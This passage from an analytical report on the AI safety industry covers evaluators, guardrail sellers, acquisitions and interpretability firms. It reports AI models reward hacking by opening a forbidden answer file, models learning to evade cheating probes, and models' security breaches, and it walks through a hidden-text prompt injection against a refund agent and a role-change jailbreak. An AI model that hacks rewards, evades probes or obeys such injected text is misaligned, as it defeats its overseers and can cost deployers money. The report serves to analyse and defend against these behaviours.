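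Irregular's work deals more closely with severe risk, but it has no public revenue figure. Investors valued it at $450 million in September 2025, when it announced an $80 million funding round. The deal under discussion a year later would more than triple its valuation, to $1.5 billion. Omer Nevo, the company's co-founder, said in September 2026 that it had 50 employees, so the new valuation would come to $30 million per employee, compared with $16 million at Vals and about $2 million at Alice. Investors paying those prices are counting on substantial growth.

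Gray Swan has over 20 customers, a mix of AI developers and other large companies. It says it has unmatched access to the leading developers, but Alice could make a similar claim.

### Selling to a handful of buyers

An evaluator that works for five developers is in a weak position when one of them asks for a discount. Suppose each developer pays $2 million a year and the evaluator spends $9 million on staff and computing, leaving a profit of $1 million. If one developer leaves and the evaluator can't cut its costs, it will lose $1 million a year. A 10% discount for all five would eliminate the profit. Depending on these payments also creates a conflict of interest, because the evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting the developers whose models it tests.

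Sacra thinks LMArena's early revenue came from a few large customers, because that revenue grew too fast to have come from many small ones. It gives a similar account of Design Arena, which had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, but those users paid nothing and most of its money came from a few developers.

Developers can also do much of the work themselves. They employ AI researchers, own the models and have far more computing power than an evaluator. Krishnan complains that model developers often produce or run the new benchmarks as well. A developer that receives a list of successful attacks can use it to train its own automated attacker, so every engagement makes in-house testing easier. Sacra notes that Vals's customers could also get similar information from the evaluation companies Artificial Analysis and Scale, or from OpenAI and Google.

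Some assets are harder to copy. Alice has a large collection of real abuse examples from its years of moderation work, and Gray Swan's competition has produced more than a million records of attacks. An outside evaluator also sees several developers' models, while an in-house team normally knows only its own. Rival developers can all hire Alice because it doesn't build a general model that competes with theirs. A developer also can't produce an independent evaluation of its own model, but this protects outside evaluators only while someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, cares about independence.

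Tests lose their value quickly. According to Krishnan, models outgrow benchmarks within months, and questions leak into the material that developers use for training. A test can no longer distinguish between the leading models once they all score 98%, and a model that has memorised the answers gets a misleading score. Vals keeps its questions private for this reason. But an evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there, and a contract may be all that stops the developer from keeping them.

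Because of this decay, developers have to buy new tests for each generation of models, which gives the evaluator repeat business. But the evaluator profits only if each test brings in more than it cost to write before it becomes too easy for new models. Suppose a set of tests costs $600,000 to write, and four developers each pay $50,000 a month to use it. The evaluator recovers its costs in three months and makes $600,000 if the tests last for six. If they become too easy after two months, it loses $200,000.

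An evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test a model before release. The developer can shorten the testing time, limit what the evaluator sees or choose someone else for the next model. Embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer, could learn more but would depend on that permission even more. An evaluator that loses early access can still test the public version, but too late to influence the release.

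Irregular's experience suggests that developers' power has limits. After the failures in its test environment, OpenAI and Anthropic announced they were still working with the company, and Nevo said its work with the major developers had expanded. Nevo has a motive to say so, but new investors' interest in the company supports the claim. The customers may have stayed because they were partly responsible for the failures. Or they may have had few alternatives, since few companies can safely test how well an advanced model hacks. An evaluator with a rare skill can therefore survive a serious mistake that might ruin a seller of ordinary benchmarks.

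### How much developers could spend

This business's maximum annual revenue is roughly the number of developers multiplied by what each spends on outside testing. Alice's marketing refers to ten leading developers, and Krishnan lists five whose model cards have cited Vals: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A total of 30 would include many smaller developers.

Developers seldom publish what they spend on outside tests, so their spending has to be estimated from evaluators' revenue. Sacra estimates that Design Arena's annualised revenue reached $60 million in July 2026. Adding LMArena's $100 million brings the total to $160 million. If ten developers paid all of it, each would spend about $16 million a year on these two companies. The true average is probably lower because some of the money came from other businesses. The invented split of Alice's revenue gave a much lower figure, $3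 million per developer for a single supplier. The table uses $3 million, $15 million and a speculative $50 million for each developer's total spending on outside tests.

| Developers | $3 million each | $15 million each | $50 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $15 million | $75 million | $250 million |
| 10 | $30 million | $150 million | $500 million |
| 30 | $90 million | $450 million | $1,500 million |

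The largest result is 100 times the smallest. Yearly spending varies by a factor of about 17, and the number of developers by a factor of only six. The bottom right-hand figure is unrealistically high, because the thirtieth-largest developer is unlikely to spend as much as the largest.

A developer's spending on outside tests depends on how often it releases models, how many tests it buys for each release and what each test costs. Six releases a year with five tests each, at $500,000 a test, would cost $15 million. If the developer ran three of the five tests itself, its spending on outside tests would fall to $6 million. A law requiring outside tests for every major release could raise spending, as could harder tests that need more computing power. Cheap automated attackers such as Shade could lower it.

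Only part of this money would pay for tests of severe risks. LMArena and Design Arena, which account for most of the revenue behind the $15 million estimate, mostly measure what users prefer. If ten developers each spent $15 million on testing, and a tenth of that went on tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, they would spend $15 million on such tests in total. Even if Irregular won all of it, that revenue would equal only 1% of the $1.5 billion valuation under discussion. Its investors must expect developers to spend far more, or the company to find other customers, such as the governments it already works with.

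Even the table's largest figure is about a quarter of New Market Pitch's $5.5 billion estimate for the whole AI safety market. Ten developers spending $15 million each would account for less than 3% of that estimate. Most of the remaining demand would have to come from deployers, and Gray Swan and Alice are using their work for developers to win those customers. Gray Swan trains its guardrail, Cygnal, on attacks from the competition it runs, and one of its investors argued that companies' security teams now want the same standard of testing as the leading developers do. Gray Swan plans to spend part of its new $40 million on expanding its product for large companies.

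## Selling monitoring and security to companies that use AI

A company that uses AI usually buys safety software to protect a particular system, such as a bank's chatbot or an online shop's refund agent. Agents add risk because they can spend money, send messages and delete files. The Indian technology site CiOL cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier.

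### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop lets an agent answer customers' emails and pay refunds of up to $100. A customer asks for his money back on a broken $40 lamp and attaches a receipt. The receipt contains an instruction to the agent to refund $900, written in white text on a white background so that people can't see it.

The guardrail reads the email and the receipt before the agent does. It is often a small AI model trained to recognise attacks, combined with simple rules that look for things like card numbers. If it spots the white text, it rejects the email, and the shop doesn't pay for the agent to process it. If it misses the text, the agent may follow the instruction and ask the shop's payment software for a $900 refund.

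A monitor then compares the proposed refund with the shop's rules and gives it a risk score, perhaps from 0 to 100. The shop might let anything below 30 through, block anything above 80 and send the rest to an employee. The shop also records the request, the score and the decision so that its staff can later work out what went wrong. The monitor has to score the refund before the payment goes out, because afterwards it can only raise an alarm.

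A $100 limit in a shop's payment software would stop a $900 refund without any AI. It wouldn't stop a $95 refund on a $40 lamp, and the shop pays for a monitor to catch that kind of mistake.

Commercial products add to this basic design. Fiddler AI, a California company, tests agents before launch, filters their inputs and outputs while they run, and helps customers find the step where an agent went wrong, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026).

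### When the software is worth its price

An invented example shows what determines whether the shop renews its contract. Its agents take a million actions a month, and 1,000 of them are harmful and would each cost the shop $50. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. An employee reviews every flagged action, which costs $2 each time. The seller charges one cent per action, and the delay from monitoring drives away customers worth $3,000 in profit. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

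| Change | Losses prevented | Cost of reviews | Fees and delay | Net monthly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45,000 | $21,780 | $13,000 | $10,220 |
| The monitor wrongly flags 2% | $45,000 | $41,760 | $13,000 | −$9,760 |
| The monitor catches only 60% | $30,000 | $21,180 | $13,000 | −$4,180 |
| Delay costs $15,000 | $45,000 | $21,780 | $25,000 | −$1,780 |
| The fee is three cents | $45,000 | $21,780 | $33,000 | −$9,780 |
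| Only 200 actions are harmful | $9,000 | $20,356 | $13,000 | −$24,356 |

Harmful actions are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In the first row, only about one alert in 12 is real. The last row shows a risk for sellers. If the agents improve, the monitor prevents fewer losses but costs almost as much to run. Deployers might respond by giving better agents more valuable work, which would raise the cost of each mistake.

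False alarms also annoy staff every day, while a missed failure may take months to notice. The shop may therefore raise the score at which the monitor flags an action. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.2% but also lowers the share of harmful actions caught to 60%. The shop's net benefit rises to $11,804, even though another 300 harmful actions get through each month. If each of those also cost someone outside the shop $20, outsiders would lose $6,000 while the shop gained about $1,600.

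Delay matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent may take many steps to finish one task. Fiddler claims its filters add less than 80 milliseconds to each request. A rival, Lasso Security, claims less than five milliseconds per decision on ordinary processors, according to the Agent Security Index, an online directory of such products. If an agent takes 20 steps and the software runs two checks at each, the total delay is up to 3.2 seconds at Fiddler's figure and 0.2 seconds at Lasso's. Neither figure measures how many attacks the software catches at that speed.

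### White Circle and Disseqt AI

White Circle, a Paris start-up with 20 staff, raised $11 million of seed funding in May 2026. Its founder, Denis Shilov, had attracted attention in late 2024 with a single prompt that got past the safeguards of every leading model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*. The prompt told a model to act like a software interface that answers every request instead of a chatbot with safety rules. Companies including Anthropic then invited Shilov to test their models privately. He concluded that businesses had too little control over what models did once people started using them.

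White Circle's customers write their own rules, and the company's specialised AI models check inputs and outputs against them. A financial company can tell the software to look for leaked customer data, while a shop can have it catch refund promises that its AI agent has no authority to make. Customers connect through a single programming interface whichever rules they enforce, according to SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M to help companies secure and monitor AI* (2026). The checks also help customers choose between models.

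White Circle says it has processed more than one billion requests. That suggests its software can handle heavy traffic, but a few busy applications could account for most of the requests. A billion requests would have brought in $100,000 at a hypothetical price of a hundredth of a cent each, or $10 million at one cent each. Nolan names only one customer, Lovable, whose product builds software from written instructions. The others include several financial technology and legal companies.

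White Circle also ran a study, KillBench, with more than a million experiments in which 15 models had to choose which of two fictional people would die. Changing a person's nationality, religion or even phone brand could change the choice, and the effect was stronger when the model had to answer in a format that other software could read. One of White Circle's investors praised the study as a sign of the company's approach. KillBench is evidence that models have hidden biases, but it didn't test how well White Circle's product catches them.

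Disseqt AI, a Dublin company started by three founders in late 2025, has raised $8 million and aims its product mainly at banks and insurers. It tests an AI application before launch, monitors it afterwards, blocks outputs that break the customer's rules and keeps records for auditors. A bank may value the records as much as the blocking, since regulators can ask how it controls its systems. Disseqt says it has worked on a large European bank's credit card services.

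Disseqt's most detailed example is an agent that answers questions from fans of a global sports league. Disseqt reports that the agent gave safe responses in 80% of tests at first and 99% after fixes, and that none of the tests it had first failed produced an unsafe response when repeated. Passing repeated tests is weak evidence that the agent would handle new questions safely. At a 99% safety rate, a million questions as difficult as the tests would still produce about 10,000 unsafe responses, though most fans' questions are probably much easier.

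CiOL notes that Disseqt has not disclosed its revenue or its number of paying customers. Both companies have investors who believe deployers will pay, and at least some deployers use their products. It is unknown how much those deployers pay or whether they renew.

### Competition from model providers

Shilov argues that model providers have mixed incentives to offer this kind of protection. They charge for a model's input and output text even when the model refuses a harmful request, so blocking the request earlier would cost them revenue. Training a model to be safer can also make it worse at tasks such as coding. And a customer may not trust a provider to judge its own model.

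A provider that blocks abusive traffic probably loses little revenue. Suppose a deployer pays it $100,000 a month and 1% of the deployer's traffic is abusive. A guardrail that blocked all the abuse would cost the provider $1,000 a month. Losing the customer to a rival with better protection would cost it $100,000 a month. The trade-off between safety and performance applies to training, so it could even encourage a provider to sell a separate filter instead of changing the model.

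Providers do sell such filters. The Agent Security Index lists Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor, all of which detect attempts to manipulate a model. Amazon's product also removes personal data and lets customers ban topics of their choice. Amazon's and Google's filters work with other companies' models. Meta gives away its Llama Guard filters. OpenAI Frontier, a product for building and running agents, is meant to give each agent suitable guardrails and access to data, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing power, so they profit when nervous customers use more AI because a guardrail is in place.

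Shilov's point about trust is stronger. A provider that checks its own model might play down embarrassing failures, and a deployer that uses models from several providers may want one set of rules for all of them. But a deployer can already use Google's filter on another company's model. An independent seller therefore has to show that its checks are better, and good evidence for that is scarce. The Agent Security Index plans laboratory tests, but in November 2026 it marked them as pending for all 17 guardrail products it listed.

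Bundled filters can win customers from specialists even if they aren't as good. In the shop example, the specialist's monitor caught 90% of harmful actions and left the shop $10,220 better off. A free monitor that caught only 70%, with the same delay and rate of false alarms, would leave it $10,620 better off. The specialist's monitor would prevent another $10,000 of losses, but its fee would cancel out that saving, and employees would have 200 more alerts to review.

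Few of the directory's 17 guardrail products come from independent companies. Six belong to companies that have been acquired or have a parent company, and eight come from large technology or security companies, including Nvidia and Fortinet. The other three are a free tool whose code last changed in January 2024 and products from Lasso and NeuralTrust. The guardrail list omits White Circle, and the directory puts many agent-monitoring start-ups under other headings. It marks 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company.

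### Who bought the specialists

Large security companies have bought many of the best-known sellers since 2024. The buyers' announcements confirm these deals but often leave out the price. Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) gives no price for Robust Intelligence, in which Cisco had already invested. The best available figure for Protect AI is an earlier press estimate of $650 million to $700 million, cited in SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire AI Security Firm Protect AI*.

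Estimates of acquisition prices can be unreliable. When Check Point announced in September 2025 that it was buying Lakera, CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* used an estimated price. In its results for that year, Check Point (2026) put the price at about $190 million in net cash. "Net" normally means minus the cash Lakera already held, and the figure may exclude shares or later payments to staff. Even so, $300 million was probably too high.

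F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, according to *CalypsoAI to Be Acquired by F5* (2025) by Cooley, the law firm that advised CalypsoAI. F5 says CalypsoAI had raised over $40 million since 2018. OpenAI (2026) gave no price for Promptfoo, and press reports of the start-up's earlier valuation ranged from $86 million to about $119 million.

The newest deals date from November 2026, when CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Dreadnode, which tests agents with simulated attacks, and Fiddler. It expects to complete the purchases by the end of January 2027. CrowdStrike hasn't published the prices, so Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M* takes them from the Wall Street Journal.

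| Company | Buyer | Price | What became of the product | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco, 2024 | Not disclosed | Core of Cisco AI Defense | Cisco |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | $650–700 million, press estimate | Part of Prisma AIRS, an AI security product | SecurityWeek |
| Lakera | Check Point, 2025 | About $190 million, net cash | Check Point AI Guardrails | Check Point; Agent Security Index |
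| CalypsoAI | F5, 2025 | $180 million | F5 AI Guardrails | Cooley; Agent Security Index |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, 2026 | Not disclosed | Joining OpenAI Frontier, with a free version continuing | OpenAI |
| Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike, announced 2026 | About $400 million, press report | To become Falcon Observe | Asianet Newsable |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike, announced 2026 | About $95 million, press report | To supply test results to Falcon Guardian | Asianet Newsable |

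The five deals with a known or reported price total roughly $1.5 billion. The table is far from complete. CTech also lists purchases by SentinelOne, Cato Networks and Tenable, and Check Point bought a second company, Cyata, in early 2026. In August 2026, Anaconda, which supplies software to programmers, bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

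These prices reflect what buyers expect deployers to spend in the future. Palo Alto's Prisma AIRS had just over 100 customers in the company's second fiscal quarter of 2026, more than triple the number a quarter earlier, according to Eberly's *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*. That is still few for a company with $2.59 billion of revenue in that quarter and a purchase price of possibly $650 million to recover. Palo Alto has since acquired Koi, which protects agents and the tools they connect to, and plans to add Koi's technology to Prisma AIRS, according to Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Koi, adds AI agent endpoint security*.

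### What changes after a sale

A start-up that joins a security company can reach many more deployers. Check Point claims over 100,000 organisations as customers, far more than a start-up's own sales team could reach, and it can add guardrails to their existing contracts. Cisco planned to build Robust Intelligence's checks into the networking equipment that carries its customers' data. As a result, more deployers may get some protection, even if fewer of them pay for it separately.

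The sale of a security company to an AI developer raises the same question of independence that Shilov asked about providers. Promptfoo tests AI applications by attacking them, and it works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others. A bank that uses it to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic now relies on a tool that OpenAI owns. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep supporting a range of providers and to maintain the free version.

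Sacra describes the free version as Promptfoo's main way of finding customers, since developers who tried it could lead their employers to the paid product. By March 2026, Promptfoo had only 23 employees but claimed that over 350,000 developers had used its software and that teams at more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo gives it a testing tool and ties to many companies that use its rivals' models.

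The code's licence offers some protection, because anyone can inspect the tests or continue developing a copy, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep paying for improvements. Protect AI had a free set of filters called LLM Guard. About a year after Palo Alto completed its purchase of Protect AI, the project was marked as no longer developed or maintained. Users can still run the old filters, but these will become less useful as attackers find new methods.

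New companies are replacing some of those that were acquired. In September 2026, the start-up AIR Security announced $50 million of funding for a firewall that checks the tools and plugins agents use (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*), and Lasso announced $30 million. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* lists 33 rounds worth $817 million between January 2025 and March 2026, though one of the largest, $100 million for Airia, came from the company's own co-founder. Fiddler raised $30 million in early 2026 and agreed to a sale later that year. If companies keep raising money and then selling, there may always be independent sellers, but few that stay independent for long. A deployer that chooses a seller for its neutrality has reason to ask what would happen to the deployer's contract and data if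 the seller were acquired.

Most of these founders were already selling security to businesses, so joining a security company probably did not change their aims much. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became a vice-president responsible for Prisma AIRS. According to DBTA's *Palo Alto Networks Officially Acquires Protect AI*, he described the sale as a way to speed up his company's work towards AI that is "secure, safe, and trustworthy for everyone".

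A founder whose main concern is catastrophic risk has more to lose from a sale. At a 20-person company, for example, three researchers might study agents that hide what they are doing, although no customer has asked for this. After a sale, the buyer would decide whether they continue or switch to working on data leaks, which customers do ask about. The founder could try to protect the research in the sale contract, but a buyer would probably pay less for a company it couldn't fully direct.

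Selling to a developer could also bring a founder closer to the most advanced models. Webster and D'Angelo expect to build their technology into OpenAI's models and infrastructure, where an improvement could reach every customer. But OpenAI's announcement is about business customers and doesn't mention catastrophic risks or tests of OpenAI's own models before release. The executive it quotes is responsible for technology in business applications.

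### Which failures the products address

OpenAI says Promptfoo's technology will help its customers find prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools, and agents that break company policy. Most sellers in this market make similar promises, and for some of these problems their products are clearly better than nothing. For example, a filter can recognise a credit card number because card numbers have a fixed format, but it will have more trouble detecting that an agent has revealed a planned merger in its own words.

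Prompt injection is harder still, since attackers can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through. Dreadnode's software automates such attacks using more than 100 methods, which helps customers find weaknesses before attackers do but can't cover methods nobody has invented yet. Agents that exceed their permissions are easier to control if the company knows which agents it has. Falcon Guardian, the CrowdStrike product that will use Dreadnode's results, therefore starts by finding the agents on a customer's systems.

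CrowdStrike has also added an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an administrator stop an agent, cut its network access and prevent it from restarting. Someone has to notice the problem and decide to act, so the switch limits damage from a fast agent only if the monitoring works well. If an administrator took ten minutes to respond, an agent taking one action per second would complete 600 actions in that time.

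These products offer much less protection against severe risks. White Circle's software can block a request for malware or help with a weapon, but only in applications whose owners have installed it. A person planning a biological attack could look for an application without a guardrail, or download a model and run it on a private computer. A deployer that wants its agent to do something harmful can write rules that allow it.

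A deployer's guardrail also cannot stop a model from escaping while its developer is still training or testing it, because the dangerous actions would take place on the developer's computers before any deployer had access. The developer could run its own monitors there, and companies such as Apollo Research sell monitoring software, but it is uncertain whether current methods would work on much more capable models.

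A deployer's monitor also usually covers only that company's agents. If an attacker used agents at 1,000 companies to send one fraudulent message each, each company might notice nothing unusual. A large security company could detect the pattern by comparing activity across its customers, as it already does for ordinary malware. The acquisitions that reduce the number of independent sellers could make this kind of attack easier to detect, if customers let their vendor combine their data.

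## Selling interpretability and verification tools

Interpretability companies look inside a model to find out why it gave a bad answer, whereas a guardrail only blocks the answer. Verification companies try to prove mathematically that software has a particular property. Both are riskier businesses than testing, because their methods may not yet work well enough, or cheaply enough, to beat simpler ones, while an evaluator can already sell a list of successful attacks. Their investors are therefore funding research as well as sales.

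Interpretability has disappointed its supporters before. Language models represent concepts through combinations of neurons, a neural network's small computing units, and in 2023 researchers began using smaller AI models to map those combinations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams then produced different maps of the same model. When researchers used the maps for practical work such as lie detection, they generally did no better than with simpler methods, so a customer who only wants a lie detector has no reason to pay extra for a deeper explanation.

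### What Goodfire's customers can see and change

Goodfire is a San Francisco public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Its chief executive is Eric Ho, who wrote the 2023 list of business ideas. According to Goodfire's 2024 announcement, Ho founded the company with Dan Balsam, a colleague from RippleMatch, and Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's interpretability team.

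A probe, one of the simplest tools in the field, detects when a model is processing a particular concept. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a model of three neurons, whose average activity is 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the subject is cats. For a new text, a probe can multiply each neuron's activity by its average for cats and add up the results. Activity of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 gives a score of 0.665, which suggests the text is about cats, while 0, 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.035. Real probes do similar sums over thousands of neurons. They take little compute to run because the model has already calculated the activity.

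Customers can also change a model's internal activity, which researchers call steering. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Balsam, describes language models that consistently said a person who'd had four drinks should drive the group home because everyone else had drunk eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to one neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Strengthening the neuron's response corrected the answer, reportedly without side effects.

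Steering often works less neatly. In Ember, Goodfire's earlier product, a weak push did nothing and a strong one produced gibberish. Balsam now attributes this to pushing in a straight line. Models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, so steering from Monday to Friday works better along the circle than straight through the middle, where there is no day.

Even successful steering leaves the flaw in the trained model. Balsam compares a model to old, tangled software that engineers have learned to read but not to rewrite. Goodfire therefore also examines training data before a customer uses it. The customer runs the data through the model, looks for active concepts that the customer did not intend to reinforce, and removes the examples that activate them.

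Goodfire's current platform, Silico, includes an AI agent that plans and runs such experiments, according to the company's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico needs access to a model's internal activity, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't give ordinary customers. Most deployers could therefore use these tools only on models they have trained or downloaded.

### Who pays for the research

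Goodfire has raised $207 million in three announced rounds: $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025, and $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic took part in the second round, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Goodfire's announcement of the third round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, lists Microsoft, Mayo Clinic and the biology organizations Arc Institute and Prima Mente as partners. It gives no revenue figures, and some of the partners may not be paying customers.

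An individual subscription to Silico costs $1,000 a month and covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Balsam said Goodfire was "not currently making significant money at this price". Larger clients hire Goodfire's researchers directly, under contracts that the interviewer described as worth seven figures, which Balsam didn't dispute. To match LMArena's annualised revenue of $100 million, Goodfire would need more than 8,000 subscribers or 100 clients paying $1 million each a year.

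OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, and its leaders spoke to the company several times in the summer of 2026 while they were investigating security breaches by OpenAI's own models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The reported price of more than $5 billion was over four times Goodfire's valuation in February. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and served several developers, according to a Chinese account of the report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire agreed in November to place researchers inside OpenAI.

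The talks are evidence that a developer valued Goodfire's staff and methods, but a company in crisis may offer more than it otherwise would. Goodfire also depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its natural customers, for the models that Silico's agents run on.

Resect AI has raised $25 million to sell enterprises tools for inspecting and modifying language models. That is about an eighth of Goodfire's funding, and Resect faces the same uncertainty about whether the methods work. An enterprise that dislikes how its model behaves can also switch to another, which may be cheaper than paying to repair it.

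### Which results outsiders can check

Goodfire's best-documented work is on Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA. Goodfire studied the model's internals with Arc Institute, whose co-founder Patrick Hsu credited the tools with extracting new biological concepts. The main paper on Evo 2 appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Nature, but its publication there doesn't by itself confirm everything Goodfire has reported finding in the model. Most of the company's other papers are preprints, published before peer review.

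Some findings are easier to check because they concern public models. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, argued in an essay that neurons are far more readable than the field had assumed. Researchers had often cited a neuron that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars as proof that models mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata found that it responded to pointed objects in general. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

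For a sample that size, chance would normally shift the result by no more than about four percentage points. The larger uncertainty is what counts as one main meaning, which anyone can judge by downloading GPT-2 XL. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that explaining each neuron separately can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that is harmless alone could contribute to a dangerous plan when combined with others. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but partly overstated. Cammarata's estimate for a newer model is about 90%, and Mowshowitz warns against comparing it directly with the earlier 1.7%. Even Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which takes the possible breakthrough seriously, describes interpretability as "very far from being solved".

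Goodfire's work on cheating bears more directly on safety. AI models sometimes exploit flaws in a test to get a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and described probes that detect it. In November, the company used such signals to change how models learn. Researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that using a probe to penalise cheating during training sharply reduced the behaviour. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reported that the experiments used models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Goodfire expects larger models to have clearer internal signals, but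 it has not yet shown that the technique works on them.

Goodfire's most commercially attractive results are harder to assess. The company claims to have halved one language model's hallucinations, or false statements, and to have found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by Prima Mente. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that one of the company's methods cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a second language model as a judge, and that another project produced about 30% more viable candidate materials. These are the company's own figures, from projects it chose to publicise. A customer would also need to know how many projects failed and whether a cheaper method would have done as well.

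### What a formal proof guarantees

Formal verification is more established. Experts have used it for decades on a few critical systems, but writing the proofs by hand takes so long that most companies can't afford it. Its commercial prospects depend on whether AI can make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.

A proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Testing can't do this, because a program that handles a million inputs correctly may still fail on the next one. Suppose the online shop with the refund agent wants its payment software to never send more than $100 at a time. A proof would rule out a $101 payment whatever the agent requested and however an attacker worded the instructions. A separate program can check every step of the proof, so the shop doesn't have to trust the AI model that wrote the proof.

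The proof doesn't show that the $100 limit is the right rule. The software could still send the same customer ten refunds of $100, because the specification doesn't forbid it. The proof also assumes that everything outside the program works as expected, including the hardware and the passwords. For example, a proof that Irregular's test software was isolated would not have revealed that the internet connection was misconfigured if it assumed the connection's settings were correct.

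A proof about the software that runs an AI model establishes little about the model's answers, and nobody has a complete mathematical definition of harmful advice to check those answers against. Verification is more promising for the systems around a model, such as those that limit what an agent can spend or which computers it can reach, because programmers can specify such limits exactly.

&Truth, a public benefit corporation founded in early 2026, announced $70 million in seed funding in October. Its founders are Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford; Ilya Sergey, who founded a research laboratory at the National University of Singapore; and Chris Hsu, a former investment executive. The company claims that AI has made proof work at least 100 times faster and that its own automation makes it another 100 times faster. Together, these speedups would reduce 2,000 hours of work, about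 a year for one person, to 12 minutes.

TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* marks the announcement as not independently verified. &Truth has not named its investors, and it has no public product, price or customer. It plans to build a "specification factory" that turns business requirements into formal rules. This would save customers much work, but a mistake in the translation could produce a valid proof of the wrong rule. The company also plans to give away its basic libraries, so it will have to earn money from something built on them.

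### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the money or performance that a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. Some supporters of commercial safety work argue that the tax can be negative, because tools that make a model easier to control also make it more valuable. In the earlier example, a developer refused to pay $2 million for a test that would save it $1 million. If the test also raised the model's value by $3 million, the developer would come out $2 million ahead and would buy the test without any new law. Goodfire uses similar reasoning in its sales pitch, promising to shape models' behaviour and improve their performance with the same platform.

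The best precedent is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Booth notes that people hailed it as a safety breakthrough in 2022 because it turned erratic language models into polite chatbots. But it also taught models to flatter their users, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions. Customers may therefore reward a developer for making a model pleasant even when that makes it less safe.

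Goodfire's results only partly support the idea of a negative performance tax. The method that cost 90 times less did not lower scores on standard tests, which would make the tax zero rather than negative. The extra candidate materials made a model more useful but not obviously safer. The claim of fewer hallucinations comes closest to a negative tax, because fewer hallucinations would make a model both more useful and safer, though false statements are a much milder danger than a model that deliberately deceives its developer.

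Critics of the argument can point out that the same tools speed up the development of more capable AI. Several uses that Balsam and his interviewer described would do so:

| Reported use | Effect on control | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Training cyber guardrails on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model | Helps block dangerous requests | Little |
| Removing half of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, without losing performance | Little | Makes the model cheaper to run |
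| Editing a model to rescue a failed training run | Little | Avoids the cost of repeating the run |
| Automating the later stages of training | Depends on the training goal | Speeds up development |

A developer could spend the savings on safety or on a larger model. The examples show that interpretability can help with both control and capability, but they don't show which effect is greater. They come from Goodfire and its users, and none measures how much faster a frontier developer would progress. Balsam wants to accelerate research, but he also signed a letter calling for international cooperation to slow AI progress and would like developers to pause after perhaps one more generation of models.

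Another risk of using probes in training is that a model penalised whenever a probe detects cheating might learn to cheat in a way the probe can't detect, rather than stop cheating. The model would then seem better behaved, but the developer could no longer rely on the probe to catch it cheating. Balsam says that in experiments, models have evaded the probe in some cases but not in others. He still opposes a general ban on the practice because he sees no plausible way to align AI without influencing its training. A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them only to check the finished model, though a model that had learned to evade one probe might also evade similar ones.

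## Audits that laws and public pledges require

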